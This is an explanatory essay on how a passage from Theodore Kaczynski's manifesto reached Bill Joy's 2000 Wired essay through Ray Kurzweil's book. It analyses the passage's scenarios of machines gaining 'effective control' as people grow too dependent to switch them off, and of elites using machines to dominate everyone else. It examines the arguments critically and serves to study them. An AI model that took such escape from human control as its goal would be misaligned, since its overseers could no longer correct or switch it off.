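# How a passage from the Unabomber manifesto reached Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" through Ray Kurzweil

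## The four authors, their texts and the order of events

*Why the future doesn't need us* is an essay by the American computer scientist Bill Joy, published in the April 2000 issue of the technology magazine *Wired*. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might make humans an endangered species. Near the beginning, he quoted a long passage about people who come to depend on intelligent machines. He had read it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where the inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted it. The passage is paragraphs 172 to 174 of *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), the 35,000-word manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, whom newspapers called the Unabomber and whose bombs killed three people.

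A few paragraphs later Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec at length, who expected robots to displace biological humans. Joy found this quotation in Moravec's own book, *Robot* (1999). Only the Kaczynski quotation came to him through Kurzweil, though according to some accounts of the essay both did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 to 1995 | Kaczynski's bombing campaign |
| Late June 1995 | The manifesto reaches the newspapers |
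| 2 August 1995 | *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* print short excerpts |
| 19 September 1995 | The *Post* prints the whole text |
| 3 April 1996 | Investigators arrest Kaczynski in Montana |
| January 1998 | Kaczynski pleads guilty |
| Autumn 1998 | Joy meets Kurzweil and receives part of his unpublished book |
| November 1998 | Moravec's book goes on sale |
| 1 January 1999 | Kurzweil's book comes out |
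| April 2000 | Joy's essay runs in *Wired* |

### Who they were

Kaczynski trained as a mathematician at the University of Michigan and became an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, but resigned abruptly in 1969, according to History.com's *This Day In History*. Smithsonian Magazine dates his move to Montana to 1971. He lived near Lincoln in a ten-by-fourteen-foot cabin that he and his brother David had built. His first bomb exploded at a Chicago university in 1978, and he carried out fifteen more attacks over the next seventeen years. Newspapers in 1995 reported three dead and 23 injured; the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) lists 24 injured. The FBI named the case UNABOM after his early targets, universities and airlines, and the press turned that into "the Unabomber". He died in prison custody in June 2023.

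Computer scientists were among the people Kaczynski hurt, which bears on how Joy read him. His bombs severely injured people in computer science at Berkeley, where Joy had done his graduate work, in 1982 and 1985. In 1993 a package bomb nearly killed David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale and a friend of Joy's. Joy wrote that he could easily have been the next target.

By 2000 Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of the American computer company Sun Microsystems. As a student he had worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and written vi, a text editor that programmers were still using twenty years later. At Sun he helped design microprocessors and coauthored the specification of the Java programming language. He had also cochaired a presidential commission on the future of research in information technology. In the essay he describes much of this career and then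 insists that he is not a Luddite, a word that comes from the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Readers might otherwise have taken him for one because he was quoting the Unabomber.

Kurzweil was fifty when he and Joy met. He had invented the first reading machine for the blind, founded companies in speech recognition and electronic music, and published a well-received book on artificial intelligence in 1990. In his new book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicted that computers would match the capacity of the human brain by about 2020, and that people would in time merge with their machines and become nearly immortal. The Kirkus reviewer found his optimism "hard to resist". Joy therefore read Kaczynski's paragraphs in a hopeful book whose author wanted most of what Kaczynski had wanted to prevent.

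Moravec was born in Austria and spent his early childhood there, according to Holt's (1998) review, *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*. At the end of the 1990s he was a principal research scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, according to Tech Monitor. He was, if anything, more cheerful than Kurzweil about being outdone by machines. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his web page for *Robot*, he called intelligent robots our progeny and described the book as an update and expansion of his earlier *Mind Children*. Burch (1998), in *BOOK*, found the same basic ideas in both books, worked out in more detail in *Robot*. Since *Mind Children* dates from 1988, seven years before the manifesto appeared, Moravec did not need Kaczynski or Kurzweil to arrive at those ideas.

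### How the manifesto came into print

For most of his campaign the bomber explained nothing. In April 1995 he wrote to *The New York Times* that he was writing a manuscript and would stop killing if a widely read publication printed it. He sent the manuscript in late June. The *Post*'s copy was postmarked 24 June, according to its publisher's remarks to the press, reported by Hernandez. *Penthouse* also received a copy. The bomber called himself "FC", for "Freedom Club", and wrote throughout as "we", although the FBI was certain it was looking for one man.

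*Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* (McFadden, 1995) sets out the Unabomber's terms. One of the two newspapers had to print the full text within three months and then run three annual sequels. In return he would stop trying to kill people, though he reserved the right to blow up property. If both papers refused, *Penthouse* could have the manuscript, but he would then kill one more person.

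To gain time, each paper printed about 3,000 words of excerpts on 2 August, less than a tenth of the manifesto. The FBI was meanwhile mailing copies to dozens of university professors, hoping one would recognize a former student, according to the Roanoke Times' *Papers Print Unabomber 'Manifesto'* (1995). Neither the excerpts nor the mailing produced a suspect.

In the week before the deadline, the two publishers, Donald Graham of the *Post* and Arthur Sulzberger Jr. of the *Times*, met Attorney General Janet Reno and the FBI's director, Louis Freeh. Reno and Freeh recommended printing, citing public safety. A Justice Department spokeswoman told reporters that the officials also hoped for tips about the bomber's identity, according to the Roanoke Times' *Unabomber's Demand Met* (1995). The Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript* reports Sulzberger's statement that the government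 had ordered nothing and that he and Graham had made the choice themselves. Graham told McFadden, "Neither paper has any journalistic reason to print this."

In the first endnote to his essay, Joy says the two newspapers published the manifesto "jointly, under duress". The duress is clear, but "jointly" is accurate only for the decision and the cost, because the text did not appear in both papers. On Tuesday 19 September 1995, the *Post* printed the complete, unaltered manifesto as an eight-page section in all 850,000 copies. The *Times* printed none of it that day, but it ran McFadden's front-page story about the decision and paid half of a bill that the *Post* put at $30,000 to $40,000.

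Many people have wrongly believed that both newspapers printed the manifesto, and the FBI's own history and History.com's *Unabomber manifesto published* (2010) both say so. The mistake is somewhat understandable, because the *Times* later put the full text on its website, on a page dated 26 May 1996, under an introductory note taken almost word for word from the *Post*'s supplement. But that was eight months after the *Post* had printed it, and Kaczynski was already in jail.

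The publishers said at the time that the *Post* printed the manifesto because it had the presses to put a separate section into every copy of a weekday paper, which the *Times* could do only on Sundays. According to *Teamwork in the UNABOMB Case*, from the Society of Former Special Agents of the FBI, the FBI suggested the *Post* for a tactical reason: the paper was sold at only four places in San Francisco, near where investigators thought the bomber lived. So few outlets would have been easier to watch. Both explanations could be true, and the publishers were unlikely to reveal a surveillance plan in their own papers. But the agents' account is a recollection that dates publication to 20 September, a day late, and the publishers' reason is better documented.

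Publishing the manifesto led to the writer's identification, though only after some months. Thousands of readers sent in names. David Kaczynski thought he recognized his brother in the text, and he gave the FBI letters and other papers for comparison. The Bureau's analysts concluded that one person had almost certainly written both those papers and the manifesto, and their analysis helped investigators get a search warrant for the cabin. Readers of the *Post* in 1995 knew the writer only as "FC", an unknown person or group, but his name was public by the time Kurzweil was finishing his book.

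### The dates of the two books

Joy met Kurzweil at Telecosm, the technology writer George Gilder's conference at Lake Tahoe, and left with a partial preprint of the book. Joy dates the meeting only to the autumn of 1998. Dembski (2021), who moderated the panel on Kurzweil's ideas there, gives the same season in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* He also remembers that the baseball players Mark McGwire and Sammy Sosa were still competing for the home-run lead. The regular season ended in late September, so the meeting probably took place that month. Whatever the exact date, neither book was on sale yet.

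People cite *Robot* under two years. Holt's review and Taylor's (1998) notice in the library magazine *Booklist* both list it for November 1998, and Burch posted his reader's review on the 25th of that month. Yet library catalogues list it under 1999, as does a later review by Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*. The likeliest explanation is that publishers often put the coming year on the title page of a book they release in late autumn. People could first buy *Robot* in November 1998. Viking published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on 1 January 1999, and library catalogues also list it under 1999.

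The two books came out within about two months of each other, with much the same theme, and reviewers treated them as a pair. *The New York Times Book Review* covered them together on 3 January 1999. The review, by the philosopher Colin McGinn, annoyed Moravec enough that he replied four days later, and he kept the reply on his website as *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*. That March the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* also grouped them. Readers who met the books this way could easily confuse them later, which may be part of why people assume that Joy took his Moravec material from Kurzweil.

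Joy's essay came about a year and a half after the conversation at Lake Tahoe.

### Quoting from a quotation

Secondhand quotation is quoting a text from another author's quotation of it instead of from the original. In an invented example, an engineer writes in an 1890 report that a new dam "should hold for thirty years if the town keeps the spillway clear." Ten years later a newspaper editor prints this as "It will hold for thirty years." In 1910 the mayor copies the newspaper's sentence, attributes it to the engineer, and stops paying to keep the spillway clear. The mayor has misquoted the engineer despite copying the newspaper accurately, and can't know this without checking the original report.

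Historians worry about this partly because someone who reads only the last version can't see what was lost. The editor dropped a condition and changed "should" to "will", and the mayor repeated both changes and relied on the editor's judgment about which sentence mattered. Readers also give a quotation the authority of the person quoted, however many people have relayed it. But these errors are useful evidence. If the mayor's speech has "will" where the engineer wrote "should", the mayor very probably worked from the newspaper, whatever source the speech credits. Scholars who study manuscripts have long used shared mistakes like this to work out who copied from whom.

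The mistakes can be accidental. One online transcription of the *Post*'s supplement has "Iffe-expectancy" for "life-expectancy" in the manifesto's first paragraph, the sort of error a scanner makes. Anyone who pasted from that file without proofreading would reproduce its errors.

Joy's endnote identifies the quotation as "the passage Kurzweil quotes" and gives the manifesto as its source, so a careful reader of *Wired* could reconstruct the path. Joy does not say in the note whether he had looked at the manifesto himself. If he knew only the three paragraphs in Kurzweil's book, he depended on that book for where the extract began and ended, and for any sense of the purpose of the rest of the 35,000-word text.

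Kaczynski wrote the passage, the *Post* printed it with the rest of the manifesto in September 1995, and Kurzweil reprinted it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy took it from Kurzweil and quoted it in his *Wired* essay in April 2000. He took the essay's quotation from Moravec directly from *Robot*.

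## What the manifesto argues about intelligent machines

Kaczynski, writing as FC, put the passage in a section of the manifesto called "The Future" (paragraphs 171 to 179). By then he has argued that industrial society makes people unhappy and unfree and that no reform can fix it. He expects it either to break down or to gain control over human behavior, probably within "40 to 100 years", and he wants it to break down. But he concedes in paragraph 167 that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world can no longer feed its population without advanced technology. So in "The Future" he tries to persuade the reader that the survival of industrial society would be worse.

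### Paragraphs 171 to 179

Kaczynski mocks the "technophiles" who think science will end famine and make everybody happy. Then, in paragraph 171, he supposes for the sake of argument that industrial society survives the next several decades and that its bugs get worked out, and he asks what kind of system it would be.

In paragraph 172, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines "that can do all things better than human beings can do them." Machines would then presumably do all the work, and people would either let them make all their own decisions without oversight or keep control of them.

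Paragraph 173 is about machines that make their own decisions. Kaczynski says no one can guess how such machines would behave, so he does not predict the results, except to say that the human race would be at their mercy. He then considers the objection that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all power. He replies that people will let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until the decisions are too complex for humans to make and people depend on the machines too much to switch them off.

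In paragraph 174 he supposes that humans keep control. An ordinary person may still run his own car or personal computer, but a "tiny elite" runs the large systems of machines. Kaczynski thinks this is already so, but he expects two changes. Better techniques will give the elite more control over everyone else, and because no one needs human work any longer, the masses will be "a useless burden on the system". What happens to them depends on the elite's character:

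- A ruthless elite may simply exterminate them.
- A humane elite may use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until most of humanity dies out.
- An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may decide to look after them, meeting their physical needs, giving everyone a wholesome hobby, and sending anyone who is dissatisfied for "treatment".

Kaczynski writes that people in the liberals' care may be happy but "most certainly will not be free", and he compares them to domestic animals.

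In paragraph 175, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists fail to develop strong artificial intelligence. Machines still take over the simpler tasks, leaving more and more of the less able workers with nothing to do. Those who keep their jobs need ever more training and have to be increasingly reliable and docile, like "cells of a giant organism". He allows that such a society might encourage fierce competition for prestige, but very few people would reach the top, and they would do so by depriving others of the chance.

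Paragraph 176 describes a mixture of these cases, in which machines do the work that matters while people shine each other's shoes, drive each other around in taxis and wait on each other's tables. Kaczynski calls this "thoroughly contemptible" and doubts that many people would find it fulfilling. He expects them to turn to drugs, crime or cults instead, unless someone engineers them to tolerate it.

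He admits in paragraph 177 that he hasn't covered every possibility, but he can think of no plausible outcome that is "any more palatable". If the system lasts, he expects that individuals will depend on large organizations more than ever, and that other people will have designed many of their physical and mental qualities. He thinks genetic engineering will probably have changed humans beyond recognition within a few centuries. He adds in paragraph 178 that technology is creating surroundings to which natural selection never adapted people, so people will either be re-engineered or adapt slowly and painfully through natural selection. Paragraph 179 reads in full, "It would be better to dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences."

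This is an argument by elimination, so it works only if it considers every possibility. Kaczynski omits an obvious one, a society where many people share control of the machines, through elections or in some other way. He may have thought this impossible, but he never argues against it in these paragraphs.

Kaczynski's target was industrial society as a whole, and a world with artificial intelligence was one of several futures he considered for it. He reaches the same verdict whether computer scientists succeed or fail, and he would have called for revolution in 1995 even if he had been sure that no one could ever build a thinking machine. However, someone who reads only paragraphs 172 to 174 would reasonably think he was warning about artificial intelligence in particular.

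### The dependence argument

Written out in steps, the argument of paragraph 173 has four premises:

1. Machines' decisions bring better results than people's decisions.
2. People therefore let machines make more and more of their decisions.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

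Kaczynski concludes that at this stage the machines are in "effective control".

In Kaczynski's scenario, humans could lose control even if the machines were perfectly obedient, with no wishes of their own, and everyone who delegated a decision to them acted sensibly. He expressly sets aside the possibilities that humans would choose to surrender power or that machines would rebel. Objecting that computers don't want power, or that no government would sign its authority away, therefore doesn't answer his argument. Recent writers on gradual loss of control have revived arguments of this form.

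Kaczynski had already applied the same pattern to older inventions. In paragraph 127 he writes that cars at first took no freedom from anyone, since people who didn't want one could keep walking. Then cities spread out until most people lived too far from work to walk, and the car stopped being optional. In paragraph 128 he grants that resisting the telephone would have been absurd and that nearly every advance looks desirable by itself, but he argues that together they take freedom away. In paragraph 173 he adds that people may come to rely on machines for judgment, as they already do for transport.

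Kaczynski's first premise needs little further defence, because he has already postulated machines that do everything better than people. Doubts about whether such machines are possible are objections to that postulate, in paragraph 172. But it isn't clear what "better" means for every kind of decision. A machine might be better than any doctor at choosing a treatment once the patient has decided whether to live longer or suffer less. It is much less clear what it would mean for the machine to be better at making the patient's decision. If people go on choosing the aims and machines only work out the means, people could delegate an enormous amount and still be in charge. Kaczynski doesn't discuss this. He could reply that aims and means are hard to separate in practice, particularly when the same machine also advises people on which aims are realistic.

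The second premise is plausible but not always true. Few parents would give their child to a stranger just because the stranger was better at raising children. But Kaczynski doesn't need everyone to delegate everything, and he could have strengthened this premise with material from elsewhere in the manifesto. In paragraph 156 he imagines a program that makes children enthusiastic about studying. Once most children have gone through it, a parent who refuses will raise a child who can't find work, so the parent has almost no choice. A company whose managers insisted on making their own decisions might face the same pressure if its competitors let machines decide. In paragraph 173 he leaves this pressure out and gives only one motive for delegating, that machines get better results.

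The third premise, or at least what Kaczynski draws from it, is more doubtful. People can often judge a decision they could not have made. A regulator who has never built an aircraft, for example, can still ground one. People who can check the machines' work and reject it keep a good deal of control. But checking works best when results come quickly and everyone can see them. It works much less well for decisions about, say, an economy, where the effects take decades and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Kaczynski writes that such a stage "may be reached", and that the human race "might easily permit itself to drift" toward it. At most he describes a possibility, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

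Whether the fourth premise holds depends largely on how fast people switch the machines off. Turning everything off overnight could well be fatal, but retiring machines one at a time might not be, especially if people had kept older methods working. But Kaczynski claims in paragraph 129 that once people depend on a technology, they never give it up except for something more advanced. There are exceptions, such as supersonic airliners, though hardly anyone depended on those.

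The fourth premise also seems at odds with the rest of the manifesto. Kaczynski wants to bring down the whole industrial system, including its machines, which is much the same step that he says would eventually amount to suicide. But he was willing to accept a great many deaths, and wrote in paragraph 168 that many people value freedom and dignity above a long life. He also thought that waiting would make things worse, because a breakdown will be more disastrous the bigger the system grows (paragraph 3). Given these views, the dependence argument is a reason to hurry, since switching off the machines will do more harm the longer people wait. Someone who puts survival first could accept all four premises and conclude instead that people should keep the machines easy to switch off.

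### Kilty's objection

Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, was unimpressed by the argument, which he had read in Joy's essay. "It's too late to worry about this", he wrote. He argued that the earth could not support anything like its present population without technology, and that humans have depended on animals and crops for thousands of years without anyone worrying about it. He had to use Microsoft's software and a format that web browsers could read even to write his complaint. He had no control over any of this, but he didn't find it a "huge burden".

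Kilty claims that people already depend on technology and that this dependence does little harm. Kaczynski had made the first claim himself at some length, but the two men disagree about the second. Kilty is surely right about crops, but a farmer who depends on wheat still makes the decisions, whereas Kaczynski was describing people who have to accept decisions that machines make. Kilty left out the machines' decisions when he restated the premise, writing that the human race might "drift into dependency on machines".

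His software example comes closer, since other people's decisions constrained him. But those people worked at a company that customers, competitors and courts could pressure. In Kaczynski's scenario, nobody understands the decisions well enough to know what to demand.

Kilty's objection still has some force. Kaczynski says he has no idea how the machines would behave, so he has given no reason to expect their decisions to be bad. If their decisions were reliably good, a person who cared mostly about comfort and safety might have no complaint. The argument that dependence would be a disaster needs a further premise, such as that the machines will end up pursuing something people don't want, or that losing control is bad in itself, however well things go. Kaczynski believed the latter.

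### Who controls the machines

Kilty disputes the elite-control argument. He writes that politicians will never leave themselves out of the elite, and that they get their power from voters, however "ignorant and superstitious." He also doubts that the masses will become superfluous, since the economy of 2000 seemed to need "every warm body" it could get.

The second point doesn't answer Kaczynski, who was asking what would follow if machines could do everything better than people. A labor shortage in 2000 shows only that they couldn't do so yet. The point about voters is better, because Kaczynski offers little against it. He says that a tiny elite will control the large systems "just as it is today", as if this were obvious. The nearest thing to evidence comes much earlier, in paragraph 67, where he quotes a guess by the Harvard law professor Philip Heymann, taken from an April 1995 *New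 York Times* piece, that perhaps 500 or 1,000 people make the important decisions. Even if Heymann was right, the public may still be able to remove some of those people from office.

But Kilty's confidence in elections may also depend on conditions that intelligent machines would change. Governments have generally needed their citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gives them a reason to listen. Rulers whose machines did all the work and fighting would have less reason to listen, and Kaczynski expected them to have better propaganda and surveillance as well. Elections might then continue without constraining rulers very much. No country has tried to run a democracy whose citizens were economically useless, so it is hard to say which man is right.

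Kaczynski's elite seems too free. In paragraph 174 it chooses between extermination and charity as though it were one person. But in paragraph 163 Kaczynski wrote that the future system might consist of several competing organizations, and that even the few people with real power would have "very limited freedom", because the system would regulate their behavior too. It also isn't clear why the elite would be immune to the dependence he describes, if ordinary people drift into relying on machines that decide better than they do. Kaczynski treats machine control and elite control as alternatives, but a society could easily move from elite control to machine control.

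Nearly everyone would agree that two of Kaczynski's three elites do something terrible. The third, the soft-hearted liberals, feed everybody, raise the children carefully and keep people occupied, and he grants that the people in their care may be happy. Many readers would prefer that to life in most of human history. Kaczynski considers it a kind of degradation, for reasons he gives earlier, in paragraph 33.

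### The power process

"The power process" is Kaczynski's name for a need that he thinks all humans have, probably for biological reasons. In his account, people need to have goals, make an effort to reach them, and succeed at least some of the time. Most people also need autonomy, meaning they direct the effort themselves, alone or in a small group. Half a dozen people can satisfy the need by agreeing on a goal and achieving it together, but not if they work under rigid orders from above.

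Kaczynski argues that people need the whole process, so getting what they want is not enough. In paragraph 34, he asks the reader to imagine a man who can have anything just by wishing for it. The man enjoys himself at first, then grows bored and demoralized, and may become clinically depressed. Kaczynski says that secure, leisured aristocracies tend to become bored and demoralized too, because their members get food and shelter without effort.

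Some aristocrats escape boredom by taking up what Kaczynski calls a surrogate activity, the pursuit of a goal that people set themselves only to have something to work toward. His example is the Japanese emperor Hirohito, who became a distinguished marine biologist. Kaczynski considers an activity surrogate if the person wouldn't feel seriously deprived without it if he had to spend his time on varied and interesting work to stay alive. He is pretty certain that Hirohito wouldn't have missed marine biology. He also counts most science, sport, art and moneymaking as surrogate activities, and he thinks they satisfy most people less than real goals do.

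Kaczynski argues that modern society disrupts the power process by making some things too easy and others impossible. People can get food and shelter with little struggle by holding a job, which takes mostly obedience. But they can't achieve security however hard they try, because their lives depend on strangers' decisions about nuclear plants, pesticides and the job market. He blames this disruption for many problems, including depression, anxiety, child abuse and eating disorders.

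In terms of this theory, the third elite, the soft-hearted liberals, turns everyone into a leisured aristocrat, and the "wholesome hobby" is a surrogate activity that someone else has picked out. Life becomes "so purposeless" that people can bear it only after engineers have removed their need for the power process or redirected it into something harmless. The theory also explains why Kaczynski would object to machines that decided everything well, because people would lose their autonomy even if they liked the results. But the term "power process" appears only once in the passage, near the end of paragraph 174, and Kurzweil's three-paragraph extract does not include its definition.

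The theory rests on weak evidence. Kaczynski argues from aristocrats, frontier farmers and a general impression that primitive people were more content. He also applies a test to Hirohito that no one could have carried out. In paragraph 43 he admits that some people seem to need little autonomy, and if there are many of them, the liberals' world would harm fewer people than he suggests. Moen (2018), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, found that Kaczynski's arguments depend on "highly implausible philosophical premises". It is easier to defend the more modest claim that most people want some say in how they live and would resent losing it even to a kind and competent master. That claim is probably enough to make the comparison with domestic animals disturbing, but it is far from a sufficient reason to abolish industry.

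None of the dependence argument's four premises involves the power process, so a reader can reject Kaczynski's psychology and still worry that people will drift into a position where no one dares to switch the machines off.

### Kaczynski's sources

None of the manifesto's numbered notes is attached to the passage. Note 29 belongs to paragraph 154 and note 30 to paragraph 184, so Kaczynski cites no one in "The Future."

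People had to guess where Kaczynski's ideas came from until the political theorist Sean Fleming went through the archives, which include copies of the journals, drafts and notes that the FBI took from the cabin. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024), he concludes that Kaczynski's critique of technology comes mainly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. Kaczynski's concepts of the power process and the surrogate activity derive from the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. "Oversocialization", his word for drilling people too thoroughly in social rules, appears to come from the French biologist René Dubos. Encyc's wiki article *Theodore John Kaczynski* lists the main sources identified in Fleming's earlier work as Ellul's *The Technological Society*, Morris's *The Human Zoo* and Seligman's *Helplessness*.

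The passage's remark about the power process, in paragraph 174, goes back to Morris and Seligman. Ellul is the most likely source for the broader picture of a "system" that no one controls. Fleming's summary of the manifesto in UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) begins with the claim that modern technology forms a single self-perpetuating system outside human control. The scenarios in "The Future" belong to a later step in his summary, where the system's growth ends in humanity's destruction or total subordination.

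Fleming names no source for the dependence argument itself or for the three kinds of elite, and he warns against inferring influence from similar wording. His example is another scholar, Staudenmaier, who placed the manifesto in a tradition of conservative German thinkers such as Oswald Spengler. The parallels looked persuasive, but Fleming found no evidence that Kaczynski had read any of these thinkers. The same caution applies to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Its rulers and citizens resemble the manifesto's soft-hearted liberals and their contented subjects, and Kaczynski uses the title's words in paragraph 170, but they had long since become a common phrase.

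Kaczynski may have worked out the argument himself. He was concerned about computers. In an undated essay addressed to the environmental group Earth First!, which Fleming found among his papers, he wrote that computer technology, genetic engineering and propaganda deserved far more of the group's attention. Most of what he needed for paragraph 173 was already in the manifesto. In paragraph 129, he had written that people become so dependent on each innovation that they can't go back, and had asked the reader to imagine what would happen if someone took the computers away.

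## How Kurzweil used the passage in his book

Kurzweil printed the passage in chapter 8 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Viking, 1999). The chapter, titled "1999", covers what computers could do that year. Kurzweil describes the companies he founded and says that their products for disabled people have given him the most satisfaction. He then opens a new section, "The New Luddite Challenge", with Kaczynski's words: "First let us postulate that the computer scientists succeed".

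Kurzweil quotes the passage without introducing it and names Kaczynski only after the last line, the one about domestic animals. Readers therefore finish both the dependence argument and the elite-control argument before learning who made them. This catches readers off guard, though Kurzweil may not have intended it to. He may have treated the passage as a long epigraph, since he opens the next chapter with two short quotations and puts each speaker's name underneath.

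The extract introduces one supposition with "First", but Kurzweil left out the next one, which comes in paragraph 175. The extract also uses "we" throughout, because Kaczynski posed as a group, though the text now carries only his name.

### The Luddites and the skill ladder

Kurzweil moves directly from the domestic animals to the weavers of Nottingham, whose families had made stockings and lace at home for generations. Textile machines ended that and shifted economic power to their owners. He tells the legend of Ned Ludd, a clumsy boy who broke two machines by accident and then got the blame whenever factory equipment was damaged. In 1812 the weavers formed a secret society and told anyone who asked that their leader was General Ned Ludd. The movement collapsed after the government imprisoned and hanged prominent members. Kurzweil dates the machines to the early eighteenth century, which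 is too early. He writes in an endnote to his first chapter that factories had replaced the cottage industry by the end of that century.

Kurzweil is fairly sympathetic to the weavers. They had lost their living, and it was little comfort to them that other people were getting better jobs building the machines. He also recalls that when advertising agencies began using Kurzweil synthesizers in place of live musicians, the musicians' union complained. His company replied that the technology was good for musicians, but he admits that this argument was poorly received because most of the people playing the synthesizers weren't union members.

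Still, he thinks the statistics show "quite clearly" that automation creates more and better jobs than it destroys. His main figures for the United States are these:

| | 1870 | Late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | 12 million | 126 million |
| Share of the civilian population | about one third | about two thirds |
| Output per person, in 1958 dollars | $530 | at least ten times as much |
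| Adults with a high-school diploma | 2 percent | over 80 percent |
| College students | 52,000 | 15 million |

The second row is misleading. In 1998 the country had roughly 270 million people, so 126 million workers were a little under half the population. Kurzweil's "two thirds" must leave out children, whereas his figure for 1870 includes them. The real increase, from under a third to nearly half, still supports his point. But the figures show only that jobs multiplied while automation spread, and they come from a period when machines could do only a small part of what people do. So they can't show what would happen if machines did everything better, which is what Kaczynski asked his readers to suppose.

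Kurzweil writes that automation removes jobs at the bottom of the "skill ladder" and adds new ones at the top, so people need more and more schooling. He then asks what happens when the ladder rises past the abilities of most people, and finally of everyone. According to his Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that technological progress keeps speeding up, the ladder will keep rising. In his view, education will then no longer be enough, and the only way to keep pace will be "for the species to merge with its technology."

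Kurzweil's real answer to the passage, though he doesn't present it as one, is that people should become partly machine. He accepts Kaczynski's supposition that machines will outdo people. If his proposal worked, it would undercut one premise of the dependence argument, that decisions will grow too complex for human beings to make, because people would become more capable too. But it would not make them less dependent, since it is harder to switch off hardware that does half your thinking than a computer you merely own. Whoever designs, sells and repairs the hardware would also have a good deal of power over everyone else. Kurzweil is writing here about how people could keep up with machines, and he doesn't discuss who would be in charge.

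### "Neither compelling nor feasible"

Kurzweil concedes that many people will dislike the idea of merging with machines. He expects the Luddite argument to shift from people's livelihoods to what a human being is. In the next chapter, set in 2009, he imagines a growing neo-Luddite movement whose main success is making continuing education a right of employment. But he doubts that the Luddites will do better in the new century than in the previous two, because they have no workable alternative.

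Kurzweil uses Kaczynski as his example. He names the manifesto for the first time and says that its writer "advocates a simple return to nature", meaning that the whole species would give up all of its technology. Kurzweil calls Kaczynski's case about the damage done by industrialization compelling, but he calls the proposed vision "neither compelling nor feasible" because there is too little nature left and there are too many people.

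*Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, quotes this verdict to show that Kurzweil considers total resistance futile. The review does not mention the three paragraphs that Kurzweil reprinted a few pages earlier. Anyone who knew the book only from this review would think Kaczynski was an opponent whom Kurzweil had dismissed.

The verdict is not quite fair to Kaczynski, who wants to be rid of a great deal of technology, but not all of it. He distinguishes technology that a small community can use without outside help from technology that depends on large organizations (The Washington Post, 1995, paragraph 208). When the Roman Empire fell, he writes, villagers could still build water wheels and make steel, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair and people forgot how the Romans had built roads. He expects that after industrial society ends,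 refrigerators would similarly disappear and people would go back to icehouses and dried food. Kurzweil is roughly right about how people would live, since Kaczynski writes in paragraph 184 that they would have to feed themselves as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters.

Kaczynski had already conceded in paragraph 167 that his plan could not keep everyone alive. He and Kurzweil agree on that, but differ over whether it rules the plan out. Kurzweil's objection is really a moral one, to letting a very large number of people die, and that is much stronger than the practical difficulty he presents it as.

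Kaczynski also would not have minded the charge that he had no alternative program. In paragraph 182 he says he has "no illusions" about creating an ideal society and wants only to destroy the existing one. He then proposes wild nature as a positive ideal, but he introduces it by saying that an ideology needs such an ideal to win enthusiastic support.

In his endnote on the manifesto, Kurzweil repeats the common mistake that the *Times* published it in September 1995 along with the *Post*. He also directs readers to a full text on the web, where they could have checked the passage themselves.

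### Why he quoted a murderer

In "The New Luddite Challenge" itself, Kurzweil never mentions that Kaczynski killed anyone, and the phrase "Unabomber Manifesto" is the only reminder of it. The killings come up in the dialogue that closes the chapter, between Kurzweil and an imaginary questioner whom he later calls Molly. Kurzweil chose which objections she raises, but some of them are good.

After some talk about computer-generated poems and pictures, Molly turns to "someone much less respectable", Kaczynski. She asks whether people aren't already as dependent on machines as he feared, given what Kurzweil has said would happen if all the computers stopped. Kurzweil answers that people are "certainly there" on dependence, though machines are not yet intelligent enough. This concedes a lot to Kaczynski, who had set his readers almost the same thought experiment in paragraph 129 and wanted the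 same answer.

Kurzweil finishes Molly's remark that the quotation was surprisingly "coherent". He says the whole manifesto is rather well written and quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who had called its language "clear, precise and calm" and its argument "subtle and carefully developed". None of the chapter's 22 endnotes gives a source for Wilson's words. The Sydney Review of Books traces them to an article he wrote for *The New York Times*, and adds that Wilson is one of the few people Kaczynski names in the manifesto. Kurzweil places Wilson at the University of California, which was slightly out of date by 1999, since Wilson had taught at UCLA until 1997 and then moved to Pepperdine University, according to the Claremont Review of Books.

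Wilson was writing about whether Kaczynski was mad. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* quotes another of his remarks on the manifesto, that if a madman wrote it, then Rousseau, Tom Paine and Karl Marx were "scarcely more sane." Kurzweil uses Wilson's words for the same purpose, to counter the popular picture of Kaczynski as a lunatic, so he does not distort them. But the quotation is not evidence that Kaczynski was right about machines, since a sane and careful writer can still be wrong.

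Molly then asks why he quoted Kaczynski at all. Over the next few exchanges he gives her three different reasons:

- Kaczynski sets out the injuries and dangers of technology as persuasively as anyone.
- The passage is an example of violent Ludditism. Kurzweil offers this one only after Molly complains that he is discrediting the Luddites by making a killer their spokesman. He says he supposes he could defend the quotation in this way, because the movement began with violence and may well turn violent again in the coming century.
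- He was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with. He admits this when Molly says that the quotation seemed to be more than an example of a fringe phenomenon.

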